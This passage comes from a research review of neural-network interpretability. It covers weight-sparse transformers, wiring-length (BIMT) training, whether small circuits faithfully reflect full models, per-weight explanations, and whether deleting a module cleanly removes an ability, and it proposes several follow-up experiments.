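Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake, and a successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a neat circuit diagram. To determine whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the tokens so far. A very long list should dilute this average and make the model produce one bracket where two are needed. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

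The disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, according to Gao and colleagues. A wiring-length penalty takes little computation itself, but if it left equally few connections, the model would probably also have to be much larger to reach the same ability.

### Small circuits can mislead

A small circuit doesn't always show what the whole network does. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

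Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

In another task, a sentence names two people and the model has to choose "him" or "her" for the first one. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the 77 circuits Drori kept were almost always wrong. Those circuits had solved the original sentences by a method the full model can't have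 been using.

Drori attributes the problem to the search, not the sparse training. Part of the problem may be that Drori set removed nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average activity, which may give more faithful circuits. Circuits from BIMT networks call for the same caution, because Nainani tested whether a circuit's output matches the network's only on similar images, and the two may not match on unfamiliar ones.

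### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one weight to zero, found where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

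To test a rule, the researchers kept the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight everywhere, and if keeping the weight only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%. They excluded rules that applied to more than half of the text and checked the remaining rules on ten samples of new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
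|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

The two story models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of explainable weights about sixfold, without any contribution from distance. Still, roughly nine in ten of the remaining weights had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear function that the rules can't express, since the rules are mostly based on a word and its immediate neighbours. Even a reliable rule only describes when a weight matters, so the weight's contribution to the computation may still be unclear.

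### Comparing networks with equally many connections

It remains unclear whether shorter connections help beyond sparsity, because connection length and sparsity have changed together. In Nainani's experiment, the BIMT circuits had fewer connections than the L1 circuits, so their better scores could come from sparsity alone.

The method of Gao and colleagues could help separate the effect of short connections from that of sparsity, because it lets researchers choose the exact number of nonzero weights. They could train one model that keeps the largest weights in each matrix, as before, and another that keeps the weights that are largest after division by connection length. Suppose a weight of 0.6 crosses the whole sheet, a length of 2.5, and a weight of 0.3 runs straight down, a length of 0.5. The first model would favor the weight of 0.6, but the second would favor the weight of 0.3, because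 dividing by length gives 0.24 for the long connection and 0.6 for the short one. Both models would be equally sparse, so any difference in the size of their circuits at the same prediction loss would come from the preference for short connections.

Another experiment would take less compute because it needs no new training. Gao and colleagues have released their sparse models and circuits, so a researcher could assign positions to the trained neurons and rearrange them to shorten the wiring. If each circuit then occupied a small region, rearranging the neurons after sparse training would be enough to produce a readable layout. If the circuits stayed spread out, the case for including distance in the training would be stronger.

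### Removing a module

The BIMT experiment most relevant to deleting abilities is the one on modular addition. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. A drawing of the trained network showed three separate branches, which looked like clear modules. When they removed one branch at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the branch.

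The three branches are therefore parts of one ability. Liu and colleagues' comparison of them to voters in a majority vote is only partly right. If each branch could usually find the answer alone, the other two would still agree on it after one was removed, and accuracy would stay high.

A better explanation is probably that each branch narrows down the answer. In two of the three branches the numbers formed circles, and earlier studies found that networks use such circles to add by trigonometry. Suppose a branch scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one. With the 59 numbers in order around the circle, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.994, so a little noise could change the result. If the network adds the scores from a second circle, on which consecutive numbers are eight places apart, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer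 scores 1.68. Removing either circle would make the margin small again.

Removing a branch didn't fully erase the ability either. Guessing would be right 1.7% of the time, and the damaged networks were still about 9 to 20 times as accurate as that. An engineer who deleted one visible module to remove an ability could leave a weakened version of it behind.

Large damage from removing a part is also weak evidence that the part is specialized. In the Two Moons network, Liu and colleagues removed the remaining connections one at a time, and every removal caused errors. A network with few connections has little redundancy, so removing almost any connection does harm. To show that a group of neurons serves only one ability, researchers also have to show that other abilities survive without it, and the modular-addition network had no other ability to test.

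When Gao and colleagues deleted a task's circuit from a sparse transformer and left the rest of the model intact, performance on that task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary. But the two MLP neurons and two head dimensions at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The model may use the others for different kinds of text, so the deletion could hurt its performance there too. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training text.

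Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing selective removal in spatially trained networks, but their test on recurrent networks showed only that removal harmed some activities more than others.

Some abilities may be separable without special training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a 2026 study by Orgad and colleagues, which found that ordinary language models depend on a compact set of weights to generate harmful content, and that researchers can prune these weights. An experiment on wiring length therefore needs a comparison with both an ordinary network and a sparse one.

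A convincing experiment would train networks on several abilities, with and without a distance-weighted penalty, and match them for accuracy and number of connections. Researchers would choose which neurons to delete for each ability using one set of data, then measure all the abilities on another. They could delete a compact region from the networks trained with the penalty, and the same number of neurons from the others, chosen for their effect on the ability. The spatial layout would have an advantage only if deleting the region did less damage to the other abilities for the same loss of the target ability.

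Researchers should also retrain each network briefly after deleting a region. If the lost ability returned much faster than a new network could learn it, much of what it needed would have survived outside that region. They should test some pairs of abilities that share knowledge and, separately, some that don't. For example, translating French and answering questions about French texts both require French vocabulary, so deleting that vocabulary would harm both abilities wherever its neurons were.
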